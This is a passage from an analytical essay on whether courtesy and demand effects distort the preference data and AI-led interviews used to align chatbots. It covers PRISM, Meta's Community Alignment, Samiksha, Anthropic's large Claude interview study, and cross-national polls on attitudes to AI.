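Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built in response, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They chose one of four replies each time. At the start of each conversation, three came from a model instructed to represent diverse values, and the fourth was an ordinary reply. For 44% of comparisons, participants explained the choice itself, which makes their reasons easier to interpret than PRISM's general feedback.

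More varied replies may also worsen social desirability bias. When one reply is openly religious and another openly secular, choosing between them reveals something about the participant, who may pick whichever seems more respectable. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Their staff audited the written explanations for quality, but participants who choose a reply out of politeness can still write a detailed, clear explanation.

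Yao and colleagues' own dataset goes further by having more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore select and rank the values behind each answer they wrote. This removes much of the guesswork, but participants also learn exactly what the researchers are interested in, and naming an admirable value takes no effort.

The selection of questions could have had a similar effect. Participants could answer a question only if they rated it at least 4 for importance to their culture, cultural distinctiveness and realism. Anyone who gave a lower rating had to find another question, so a tired participant had a reason to give higher ratings. The procedure also made it fairly obvious that the researchers hoped to find cultural differences.

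However, participants gave their own views separately from what they thought their community expected. The farmer's cousin could report that his village expects people to respect elders' advice, and then say that he would welcome an assistant that corrected that advice. He might still soften the second answer, but he wouldn't have to use it to show that he knows what his village expects.

### Ratings and forced choices

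A forced choice between two replies removes some distortions that affect ratings. As a rough model, a person's score for a reply is

score = fit with values + quality + fit with what the project seems to want + habit

A rater's habit of scoring generously raises the scores of both replies equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but her beliefs about what the project wants can affect it unless both replies fit them equally well. If she defers to one reply because it sounds more official, expert or Western, a forced choice between the two will also reflect that deference.

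Developers commonly use a formula of this kind to turn hidden scores into choices:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of the two replies. Suppose reply A cites a ministry and reply B gives plain local advice. Privately, villagers slightly prefer B, so *a* − *b* is −0.4 and 40% would choose A. If citing the ministry adds 0.8 to A's score, the difference becomes +0.4 and 60% choose A. A model trained on these distorted choices would learn to cite ministries, even to people who prefer replies that don't.

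PRISM gives only hints about whether people defer in this way. Kirk and colleagues found that longer replies and replies ending in a question scored higher in comparisons between models, while refusals and replies with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower. Participants trying to reward an AI company's cautious style would probably have done the opposite. But all the measured features of style together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe one participant who dismissed factually correct replies about Covid vaccines as propaganda, so an official tone may repel some people. A proper test would show people the same advice with and without the official source.

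Ratings can show that a participant thinks both replies are terrible, while a forced choice records only which one they picked. Kirk and colleagues used sliders partly to capture how strongly people felt, and accepted that one person's 70 might not mean the same as another's. This matters more in international comparisons, because people in different countries also tend to use scales differently. Comparing the scores that one person gives to two replies avoids most of the problem, but not near the top of the scale. If someone privately rates two replies at 85 and 95 but adds 20 points to each out of generosity, both scores end up at 100 and no longer show which reply they preferred.

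### Instructions and other cues

PRISM's instructions to participants changed both what they discussed and which models did well. When participants could talk about anything, they tended to ask about recipes, travel and popular culture. When asked for something controversial, they turned to abortion, gender identity and the conflict between Israel and Palestinians. One model, zephyr-7b, ranked highly in the controversial conversations but not in the unguided ones, and claude-2 did the reverse. The researchers wanted a mixture of topics, but a ranking based on PRISM partly reflects how many conversations of each kind they requested.

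Smaller cues in the wording of questions can also affect the answers. The question about an ideal AI included the suggestion that it might behave differently in "professional assistance vs. storytelling", and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that participants often repeated that distinction. Participants were also asked to describe their values, and the examples given were the values they would teach their children and the qualities they look for in friends. Common answers were honesty, hard work and empathy. Participants may well hold those values, but people would also want to be seen to hold them. *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses these descriptions to personalise models, so a model could be adapted to the person a participant would like to be.

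To measure a cue's effect, researchers need to vary it while keeping everything else the same. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), annotators compared the same pairs of replies, shown in random order, with and without a label marking advertising. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) applies this method to screen layout. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations, either unaided or with suggestions from a language model in one of three formats. A preference project could vary the name of its sponsor in the same way.

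Consistent answers cannot replace such a test. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and found very similar preferences in both, with reliability of 0.975 when the label was present and 0.966 when it was absent. But a cue that most annotators defer to would affect both halves alike.

### Paying local people to judge AI

PRISM participants did a one-time job, but people who evaluate AI regularly may want more work from the same employer, which gives them a stronger reason to please it. Samiksha, an evaluation project in India, employs such people through Karya, which offers paid digital work to low-income communities. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs Samiksha with Karya and Microsoft Research, reports more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations.

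*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which 15 workers wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Twenty-three workers, including 12 of the writers, judged three models' answers for 20 rupees per evaluation. They answered "Yes", "Somewhat" or "No" to questions such as whether a reply was clear, chose between pairs of replies, and recorded spoken explanations of their judgements. Example questions influenced what the workers wrote. Several asked about rat bites after seeing an example about snakebite.

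During their training, workers became much more willing to criticise once they understood that they were evaluating the chatbots and not being evaluated themselves. This suggests that fear of giving a wrong answer had held them back more than any kindness towards the chatbots. But Hamna and colleagues report the change as a lesson from running the project, not as a measured effect.

The finished ratings don't look especially lenient next to those of two language models doing the same job. The models scored nearly everything close to the maximum, while workers' scores were lower and more varied. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an earlier evaluation of models in Indian languages, shows a similar pattern in one set of results. Workers' average scores for 12 models ranged from 3.90 to 4.95 out of 5, and a language model gave higher scores to 11 of the 12. But the language models used as judges gave such high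 scores that workers could score below them and still be kinder than they would be in private.

Most workers probably don't depend on Karya for a living. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* reports that the organisation had signed up 134,565 workers and paid out $3.2 million by January 2026, or about $24 each. But a few earn much more. A woman in Assam had made $1,500 and put it towards some of her family's daily expenses, and a student in Kerala said that she could now support herself. Bali's *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty* puts the pay at 20 times the minimum wage, and people with a job like that have good reason to keep it.

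Wanting to keep the job could also make workers more critical of the chatbots. Karya's coordinators ask for detailed explanations, so an ambitious worker might look for extra faults to seem thorough. The spoken explanations make careless clicking harder, but they could also let staff link a harsh judgement to a particular voice.

Good pay could reduce courtesy if workers receive it regardless of their answers, but it also gives them more to lose. Existing datasets can't show whether it reduces or increases courtesy overall. In PRISM, all participants received the same hourly rate and were identified by codes instead of names. In Community Alignment, better-paid participants differed from the others in education or country, so comparing their answers wouldn't isolate the effect of pay.

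The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes a different safeguard, in which Samiksha's organisers showed a sample of the evaluations to experts and partner organisations. These reviewers confirmed that workers had understood the criteria and judged quality much as the reviewers themselves did. This is good evidence against misunderstanding but weaker evidence against courtesy bias, because the partners may also want the project to go well.

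Researchers could test directly for leniency by assuring a random half of the workers that their ratings are anonymous and can't affect future work, then giving all the workers some replies with known errors. If the assured workers penalized the errors more, the others had probably been lenient. The Collective Intelligence Project's plans for 2026 included an evaluation of farming assistants with Karya and Anthropic. That evaluation would suit this test because Anthropic is an AI developer, and workers could easily assume that it wants high ratings.

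## Do people answer an AI interviewer more frankly?

An AI interviewer is a program that uses a language model to ask questions and write follow-ups based on the answers. If one replaced the visitor, the farmer would not be facing a guest or someone of higher rank, so she might finally mention that the assistant got the pest's name wrong. But if the assistant itself conducted the interview, she would be criticizing it directly, after it had been friendly to her for ten minutes. Experiments comparing AI and human interviewers are still too small to show which effect matters more. Older research on computers suggests that whether people are franker depends on the topic.

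People have long told computers things they don't tell other people. In a 1995 survey, Charles Turner and colleagues randomly assigned American teenage boys to answer questions about risky behaviour either on paper or on a computer that played the questions through headphones. Estimates of injection drug use were at least three times as high in the computer group. *MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) cites other work in which anonymous digital interfaces drew franker answers than human interviewers, particularly on sensitive topics.

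The evidence so far concerns secrets about oneself, but in 1999 Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney studied what people say about the computer itself. After being tutored by a computer, participants rated its performance more favorably if they answered on that computer than if they used a different one or a paper form. People might therefore answer an AI interviewer more frankly about drug use but more flatteringly about AI.

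### How Anthropic's interviewer works

Anthropic has run by far the largest AI-led interview studies about AI, using a version of its own model, Claude. The tool, Anthropic Interviewer, works in three stages (Anthropic, 2025). In the planning stage, researchers set the goals, the model drafts an ordered list of questions, and the researchers edit it. The model then interviews each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, covering the planned questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. In the analysis stage, the model and a researcher go through the transcripts to answer the original questions and find quotations, while another AI tool groups the themes and counts how many people raised each.

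The model's instructions for the planning stage included the researchers' hypotheses about each group of participants. Experimenters often keep hypotheses from the staff who deal with subjects, because the staff may reveal them. The Philippine interviewers of the 1960s knew how easily a clarifying question becomes a hint. A model that drafts questions with a hypothesis in its instructions could also hint at it, and would repeat the hint in every interview.

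Anthropic first tried the tool on 1,250 people from crowdwork websites: 1,000 workers in a range of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Of the 1,000 workers, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker described keeping quiet when a colleague said they hated AI. The fact-checker was clearly franker with the interviewer than with the colleague, but an AI company's chatbot is about the easiest audience for admitting that you use AI. People who hate AI may find it harder to be frank with the chatbot.

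After the interview, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 99% said they would recommend the format. No comparison group did the same interview with a human or through a plain form, so these ratings have no baseline. Courtesy may also have raised them, since the Bangalore drivers were very positive about a product when its owner asked.

Anthropic lists "demand characteristics", Orne's term, as a limitation. Participants knew that an AI was asking about their use of AI, and this could have changed their answers. Anthropic also gives social desirability bias as one possible reason why people's descriptions of their work didn't match usage records. In the interviews, 65% said that AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. In records of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49% of tasks. However, the records came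 from different people, and someone who appears to have handed over a whole task may have reworked the result later.

### 80,508 conversations

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic invited people with Claude accounts to talk to the interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Anthropic filtered these from 112,846 responses.

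The interviewer, the topic and the sponsor all belonged to Anthropic. Two participants posted their transcripts online, as *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Both transcripts begin with the same script, in which the model introduces itself as an AI interviewer from Anthropic, and end with a promise that Anthropic will use the findings to build Claude. Only existing users could take part, so people who had tried Claude and given up on it were largely missing.

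The order of the questions also favoured AI. The interviewer first asked what people had last used a chatbot for, what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. It asked only afterwards how AI might develop in ways that went against their vision or values.

Anthropic reports that 81% of people said AI had taken such a step. But in both posted transcripts, the interviewer asked the participant to describe a time when this had happened without first asking whether it had, so anyone without an example would have had to contradict the question. If the other interviews used the same wording, the 81% is probably too high.

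The follow-up questions could have influenced the answers too. Anthropic found that many people began by talking about productivity, then turned to family and free time when the interviewer asked about the hope behind it. That question may have uncovered what they really cared about, but it also implies that getting through email faster isn't a good enough answer, and spending more time with one's children is a very respectable one. The interviewer also tended to sum up people's answers and ask whether the summary was right, which makes it easy to agree.

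The interviewer praised nearly everything. It called one participant's comment "beautifully articulated" and another of his remarks a "profound insight". But such praise could reward criticism as much as enthusiasm, and the interviewer gave it to critics too. The participant in *Interview with Claude*, a visual effects artist who was losing work to AI, accused Anthropic's staff of hubris and asked whether they thought a single mother in a data entry job was redundant. The interviewer thanked the artist for being direct.

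The most common concern was that AI is unreliable, which 26.7% of participants raised, and 10.8% said it is too agreeable. Courtesy clearly didn't stop everyone from criticizing AI, but these figures can't show how many people held back because of it.

Anthropic acknowledges that its participants already valued AI, that asking about hopes first may have led them to dwell on the positive, and that they may have made less effort by the time they reached the question about concerns. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay about the study, cites figures from the study's appendix showing that 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. The drop could be due to tiredness or politeness, or some people may have had no concerns.

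### What question order can and cannot explain

Anthropic argues that the order of the questions can't fully explain its main finding, that hopes and fears about AI go together. For example, people who value emotional support from AI are three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. If the structure of the interview had created these links, Anthropic would expect them to be about equally strong for every topic. Instead, they ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce.

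This is reasonable, but order effects can vary with the vision being discussed. Asking people what would go against their vision invites them to name its downside, and dependence is a more obvious downside of emotional support than job loss is of starting a business.

The argument also doesn't show how many concerns people kept to themselves. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 160 value emotional support, 120 privately fear dependence, and 58 do both. We would expect about 19 people to be in both groups by chance, so the actual overlap is three times as large. Now suppose politeness keeps half of the fearful people quiet, whether or not they value support. Only 60 mention the fear, and 29 of them value support. We would expect about 10 by chance, so the overlap is still three times as large, even though half of the fearful people didn't mention their concern.

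The essay also reports that the researchers were surprised by how candid people were, and thought this was partly because people risk little by being vulnerable when the listener isn't a person. A reader commented that they had put simple open-ended questions inside products, without any AI, and also received intensely personal answers. Having a randomly chosen group answer the same questions on a plain form would have shown how much the AI interviewer added to people's candor.

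An interview with an AI isn't necessarily private, either. For sessions after 23 March 2026, Anthropic reserves the right to combine interview answers with summaries of how people use Claude. It uses automated techniques meant to protect privacy, but these may not reassure a nervous participant.

### Why did so few people mention jobs?

Anthropic also paid for a conventional survey at about the same time. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results as the Anthropic Public Record. In that survey, 64% were worried about AI causing job losses, whereas only 22% of the people interviewed by Claude raised jobs or the economy. This gap is weak evidence that people held back out of politeness to Claude, because the two exercises differed in almost every other way as well.

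| | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Claude users in 159 countries | A sample weighted to match the US population |
| How concerns came up | One open question, with follow-ups | A list of 20 possible harms |
| What counted as a concern | Anything that Claude identified in the transcript | "Somewhat worried" or stronger |
| Concerns per person | 2.3 on average | About 6 or more on average |
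| Worried about jobs | 22.3% | 64% |

Some of the gap arises because the survey and the interviews covered different groups of people. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. In the interviews, the rate among North Americans was 24.6%, slightly above average. Comparing the daily users with the North American interviewees, who also used AI, reduces the gap from 42 points to about 29, though the two groups are still far from identical.

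The list probably explains much of the rest. People tick worries that they wouldn't have thought of themselves, and a mild worry counts as much as a severe one. Anthropic doesn't give the average number of worries per person in the survey, but its other figures imply at least about six, since 64%, 56% and 52% of people had the three most common worries and at least a quarter had each of the other 17. That is at least 2.6 times as many as in the interviews, while the figure for jobs was 2.9 times as high. The gap between the survey and the interviews was therefore only a little wider for jobs than for worries in general.

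The comparison can't rule out that courtesy led people to voice fewer worries of every kind in the interviews. The survey doesn't measure people's private views either, since someone working down a list of 20 harms may tick a few out of habit, or because worrying about other people's jobs seems decent. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of the interviews, warns that its measures depend on what people "happen to mention" and need checking in structured surveys.

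Only 15% of the survey's respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, a lower share than for any other institution on the list. This shows little sign that they wanted to please Anthropic, which paid for the survey. But YouGov recruited them from its own panel, so they probably had Anthropic less in mind than people chatting with Claude on Anthropic's website did.

### Experiments with AI and human interviewers

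To find out whether people are franker with a machine, researchers need to assign the interviewer at random. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI interview?* with 41 university students, who discussed a time they had asked for help with their studies and a time they had needed help but hadn't asked. All the students used the same chat window, and they knew whether they were chatting with a small language model or a trained human interviewer in the next room.

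Interviews in both groups lasted a median of 28 to 29 minutes. The AI took about 3 seconds to produce each question, while the human interviewers took 39. The AI asked an average of 31 questions per interview, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected 65% more text. Students wrote somewhat less per answer to the AI, and their answers were about as specific, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference on either measure.

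Guven and colleagues didn't measure frankness, and more text doesn't necessarily mean more frankness. The most relevant result concerns a button that let students skip a question. Five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer used it, 22 times in total, while none of the 21 with a human interviewer did. If the interviewer made no difference, chance would produce this split only about 2% of the time.

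Guven and colleagues treat the skipped questions as a weakness of the AI interviewer. They suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the interview more like a survey, or that they were tired of its repetitive questions. If refusing did feel less rude, some students with a human interviewer presumably answered questions they would rather have skipped. A consultation might be better off with skipped questions than with answers given out of politeness. A villager who skips a machine's question about correcting elders has at least not approved a rule she dislikes. But the result would have been the same if five students had simply been bored.

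Liu and Yu come closer to testing frankness. They compared human-led and AI-led interviews with 10 researchers about using AI in academic work, and found that the AI interviews drew more candid answers on sensitive topics such as academic integrity. People also told a human interviewer about AI's failings, including a philosopher who described an AI that had wrongly placed an article in another author's collection.

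The extra candour fits the older findings about secrets, but it doesn't show whether people are kinder about AI when an AI is asking. It could also easily be due to chance, since it comes from only 10 people, in fields as different as philosophy and microbiology. Liu and Yu's larger comparison, of 121 AI interviews with 1,271 human ones from an existing collection, doesn't help because it measured things like variety of vocabulary, which don't show whether someone is flattering the interviewer.

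An AI interview may also change the opinions it is meant to record. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) warn that AI interviewing could affect the measurement of political attitudes in unintended ways, and note that longer interviews take respondents more time and thought. A person who spends ten minutes explaining her view to a chatbot might think differently about it afterwards.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI systems that interview people by voice, suggests using them for sensitive topics such as money and sexuality, where people may want to look good to a human interviewer. That seems sensible, but these systems may not suit questions about AI, because the interviewer is an example of what people are judging. A fair test would ask people to criticise a particular assistant, and randomly assign them to be interviewed by that assistant, an unrelated one or a person, or to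 fill in a form.

### An interviewer without a background

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) raise a different objection to AI interviewers in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*. They argue that an interviewer's background is part of how an interview works. Somebody who grew up poor may talk more easily about debt to an interviewer who did too. Good interviewers also keep asking themselves how their background affects what people tell them, and they report their conclusions so that readers can judge the findings. Claude has no life history to share and, in their view, no capacity to reflect on how participants see it. They add that this doesn't make it neutral, since a model can reproduce its developers' views and the views in its training data.

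The objection is strong here, because an interviewer who thought about her position would surely have noticed that she worked for the company under discussion, and might have told participants that criticism was welcome. But Anthropic's researchers can do that thinking for the model, and they have started to with their list of limitations.

Researchers can also fix an AI interviewer's script, publish it and vary it at random to a greater extent than they can with human interviewers. In Bangalore, nobody, including the foreign interviewer herself, could separate the effect of her status from that of her manner. A model can ask thousands of people the same questions and praise only a random half of them. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* describes an experiment of this kind, in which the interviewer asked some people no follow-up questions, asked some to confirm what they had meant,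 and asked others to elaborate or add relevant information. For *InterviewPlayground* (2026), researchers had five AI interviewers cover the same three topics with 450 people, using a common format for the interview guides.

The reply only works if researchers use these possibilities. Guven and colleagues published their prompts and interview guide, but Cotter and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't disclose the instructions behind its follow-up questions in the large study. Even with a fixed script, interviews still vary, because a model words its follow-ups differently each time and companies can update commercial models without notice. Guven and colleagues ran their model on their own computers partly for that reason.

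Anthropic could have asked a random half of its 80,508 participants about concerns before hopes. With about 40,000 people in each half, it could have measured the effect of question order on job worries to within about 0.6 percentage points. It could have tested the effects of the praise and the company's name in the same way, at almost no extra cost. Researchers would first have to suspect that these things matter, which is the kind of reflection Cotter and colleagues want from an interviewer.

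## Are people in poorer countries more hopeful about AI, or more polite?

Most international polls find more worry about AI in rich countries than in poorer ones, and Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users fit this pattern. In those interviews, 18% of participants in Sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in Central and South Asia voiced no concerns, about twice the share in North America (8%), Oceania (8%) and Western Europe (9%). A developer could conclude from these figures that people in Africa and South Asia want AI with fewer safeguards, which would be a bad mistake if the participants there were mostly being polite to Claude.

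The difference in overall attitude was smaller. Claude rated each participant's attitude to AI on a seven-point scale, and rated at least 60% of participants in every country as positive. The share not rated positive ranged from 24% in Sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe.

Surveys of whole populations show the same pattern. In a United Nations Development Programme survey, more than 60% of people in developing countries, and 83% in China, trusted AI to serve society's best interests (The Star, *Study*, 2025). In September 2026, the polling company Gallup published World Poll results from the first 37 of a planned 140 countries. Positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in every one of these 37 except the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell,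 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also surveyed people in 37 countries in 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes concerns about AI as especially widespread in high-income countries. Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in those countries were also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

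However, Pew's survey from the year before shows almost no extra hope in poorer countries. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Poushter, Fagan and Corichi asked people in nine middle-income and 16 high-income countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. On a simple average of the country figures, 32% of people in the middle-income countries and 36% in the high-income ones were more concerned, while 16% in both groups were more excited. The biggest difference was in the share who gave no answer, which was 12% in the middle-income countries and 3% in the others. Among people who did answer, the gap in concern shrinks to about two points.

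### What each explanation predicts

Several things could make people in poorer countries sound more positive about AI, and they have different consequences.

| Possible reason | What we should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| AI offers more opportunity there and has threatened fewer jobs | People hope for things that are scarce locally, and worry grows as AI reaches their work |
| Surveys reach different kinds of people | The gap shrinks in samples that represent whole populations |
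| Less democratic government | Approval follows democracy scores, even among countries with similar incomes |
| Courtesy towards the asker | Approval falls when people answer privately, or when the sponsor has no stake in AI |
| Acquiescence | People agree that AI is good, and also agree that it is dangerous |
| Face-to-face interviews | The gap disappears when everyone answers in the same way |

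Anthropic favours a mixture of the first two explanations. It suggests that people in emerging economies tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead, that AI has not yet visibly entered many people's work there, and that Claude's users are probably early adopters.

Participants' hopes are consistent with AI offering them real opportunities. Learning was the main hope of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide, and some of them mentioned teacher shortages and the cost of tutors. Starting a business was a more common hope in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. One Ugandan entrepreneur said that investors rarely fund people from Africa. Someone being polite might praise AI, but they would have no particular reason to praise its teaching rather than its help with organising their calendar.

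In a separate survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in middle- and low-income countries, nearly 80% expected AI to improve education and learning, Stuff reports. That figure is very high, but hope about education is also a respectable answer to give. A charity that works with young people helped run the survey, so some respondents may have given the hopeful answer it would like to hear.

### Who answers, and how

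Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries in its survey, but in only one high-income country, Israel. It telephoned people in 13 other high-income countries, used an online panel in Australia, and combined online and telephone interviews in the United States. Comparing these countries therefore cannot separate the effect of income from the effect of the interview method.

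Israel, where Pew interviewed people face to face, had the highest share who were more excited than concerned about AI, at 29%. We would expect this if meeting an interviewer made people more positive, but one country is weak evidence, and Israelis may simply like technology. In Brazil, where Pew also interviewed face to face, 48% were more concerned than excited, about the same as in Italy and Australia. Concern was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, where Pew interviewed people by phone.

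The gap between poorer and richer countries is wider in Anthropic's online interviews than in Pew's survey, the opposite of what we would expect if politeness to a visitor were the main reason for it. The same chatbot interviewed all of Anthropic's participants, and Sub-Saharan Africans were still twice as likely as North Americans to voice no concerns. The comparison is loose because the two studies asked different questions and Anthropic interviewed only people who had Claude accounts.

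The choice of participants affects the results. Latin America and the Caribbean were the second most positive region in Anthropic's study, but Brazil was among the most concerned countries in Pew's. Brazilians who use Claude are presumably much keener on AI than Brazilians in general. Some regional samples were also small. Anthropic interviewed about 2,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa and fewer than 500 in Central Asia, compared with about 23,000 in North America.

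Surveys of whole populations have a different weakness, because many respondents know nothing about AI. Pew found that the share of people who had heard a lot about it closely tracked national income, rising from 12% in Kenya to about half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI, yet only 9% gave no answer when Pew asked how it made them feel. Pew describes these as shares of all adults, so at least 40% of Kenyan adults must have reported feelings about something they had never heard of.

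The figures are odder still in India, where 35% of adults had heard nothing about AI but 89% trusted their country to regulate it effectively. At least 24% therefore trusted India to regulate something they had heard nothing about. Their answers may reflect trust in India, politeness to the interviewer or a habit of answering favourably, but they can't reflect a judgement about the regulation of AI.

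### Politeness is not a national trait

Research on response styles gives only weak support for discounting the answers of Asians or Africans on the grounds that they are simply more polite. *Survey Response Styles Across Cultures* (2012), a review by Timothy Johnson and colleagues, does warn that researchers can mistake differences in how people answer for differences in what they think. It finds that people in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual, more often give answers that make them look good. The pattern appears between countries, between ethnic groups within a country and between individuals.

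The best-known test of acquiescence in a culture with a reputation for hospitality is Debra Javeline's *Response Effects in Polite Cultures* (1999). She used a split-ballot design in Kazakhstan, in which a randomly chosen half of the respondents hear a statement and the other half hear its opposite. Suppose 70% of one half of a village agree that AI will make farmers' lives better, and 45% of the other half agree that it will make them worse. Random selection makes the halves alike, and the two shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of villagers would agree with whichever statement they heard. An ordinary survey containing only the first statement would show 70% support without revealing this overlap.

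Javeline found more acquiescence among ethnic Kazakhs than among ethnic Russians in Kazakhstan. A single politeness score for the country would therefore have been wrong for both groups.

Other comparisons are also evidence against treating response styles as fixed national traits. In a 2005 study of 19 countries, Johnson and colleagues found less acquiescence where people accept large differences in power, even though deference would be expected to increase it. Anne-Wil Harzing compared questionnaires in 26 countries in 2006 and found that people chose the middle of the scale more often when answering in English and the extremes more often when answering in their own language. In Bangalore, drivers favoured the interviewer's video much more than students did, so adjusting all Indians' answers by the same amount would probably overcorrect for the students and undercorrect for the drivers.

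It is easy to pick evidence from East Asia that fits a stereotype of polite respondents. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, so the country's low level of concern is weak evidence of courtesy. In Anthropic's interviews, East Asians were as negative about AI as North Americans.

### Asking about danger instead

A person who always hides worry out of politeness should hide it even when a survey asks about it directly. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* is based on an online survey in 33 countries and territories in mid-2025, which asked how serious a problem the dangers of AI were. GlobeScan published the figures for Gen Z, roughly people in their late teens and twenties. The averages in the table cover Pew's nine middle-income countries and the 13 of its high-income countries that GlobeScan also surveyed.

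| Country or group | Pew: more concerned than excited, all adults | GlobeScan: dangers "very serious", Gen Z |
|---|---|---|
| India | 19% | 40% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 39% |
| South Africa | 30% | 39% |
| Kenya | 31% | 34% |
| Brazil | 48% | 23% |
| Italy | 50% | 13% |
| United States | 50% | 40% |
| Nine middle-income countries | 32% | 33% |
| 13 high-income countries | 37% | 23% |

The gap between richer and poorer countries reverses. India goes from being one of the least worried countries to tying with the United States as the most worried, while Italy goes from among the most worried to among the least. The difference in age doesn't easily explain this, because Pew found that younger people were less concerned than older people in most countries.

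These answers rule out the simplest politeness explanation, that people in poorer countries won't say anything bad about AI. They don't prove that young Indians are privately very afraid of it. Listing AI among possible global problems implies that it may well be one, and a polite person could agree with that as readily as with praise. Some people may also call every problem on the list very serious. GlobeScan could check this by comparing each person's rating of AI with their ratings of the other problems.

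Chinese respondents, by contrast, were positive about AI in both surveys. China had the highest trust in AI in the UN survey, and only 13% of its Gen Z respondents in the GlobeScan survey called the dangers of AI very serious. Acquiescence can't explain both results, because going along with the second question would have meant reporting more danger. Chinese respondents may really be optimistic, or some may be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

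Acquiescence is also unlikely to explain Gallup's results. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that interviewers ask a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so a habit of saying yes would raise reported worry along with reported happiness. But the countries near the top for worry were mostly Western, including the Netherlands, Canada and the United Kingdom. Courtesy could still play a part, since a courteous person might say yes to feeling happy about AI and no to feeling worried.

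People in Egypt and Palestine evidently didn't feel obliged to give positive answers about AI. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026), Gault quotes Diego-Rosell, who suggests that people already under stress may also react more negatively to AI. Elsewhere, general optimism may make people more positive about it. An end-of-year survey by a separate polling network, described in Gallup Pakistan's *A Divided World Looks to 2026* (2026), found more optimism about the coming year in the Global South and more anxiety in the West. So part of the gap in attitudes to AI may have little to do with AI, though a general habit of giving cheerful answers would produce the same result.

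The kinds of worry people mentioned to Claude are more direct evidence against the courtesy explanation. Participants in Africa, South and South-East Asia, and Latin America raised fewer concerns overall, but the concerns they did raise leaned towards unreliability and jobs. Concerns about governance, misinformation and existential risk dropped more. Someone trying to be polite to Claude would do the opposite, because telling a chatbot it is unreliable is ruder than worrying about weak regulation. The pattern fits people who use AI but haven't followed Western debates about it.

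National income also doesn't explain the differences among rich countries. YouGov found that people in English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than people in Western European ones. Between 45% and 66% of people in each country expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, with Britain and Australia both at 66%.

### Democracy and approval of AI

People in less democratic countries tend to approve of AI more. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) compared national averages from KPMG's online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. A country one point higher on the index scored about 0.13 points lower on acceptance of AI. Adjusting for age, sex, education, income per head and AI literacy reduced the difference to about 0.05 points. After the same adjustment, people in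 more democratic countries also rated AI as less trustworthy, but the difference in their willingness to rely on it could not be distinguished from chance.

Emerging economies were more positive than advanced ones in this survey too, and controlling for the democracy score reduced their lead by 35% to 40%. Democracy may not cause that much of the gap, because it goes along with wealth, education and a free press, and 47 countries are too few to separate them well. The results were similar with democracy scores from 2017, so the recent spread of AI can't have created the link by weakening democracy.

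Kiss and Rosa-García offer several reasons why people might really approve. Citizens who are used to unexplained decisions may mind them less from a machine, and people who defer to authority or defend existing institutions may extend that attitude to AI. Fear could produce the same averages, as it may have in the African autocracies that Tannenberg studied. Even without an interviewer, people filling in a web form may still suspect that somebody in power will read their answers. Egypt is one of the least democratic countries in the data, but Gallup's poll found negative feelings about AI there, which doesn't fit either explanation well.

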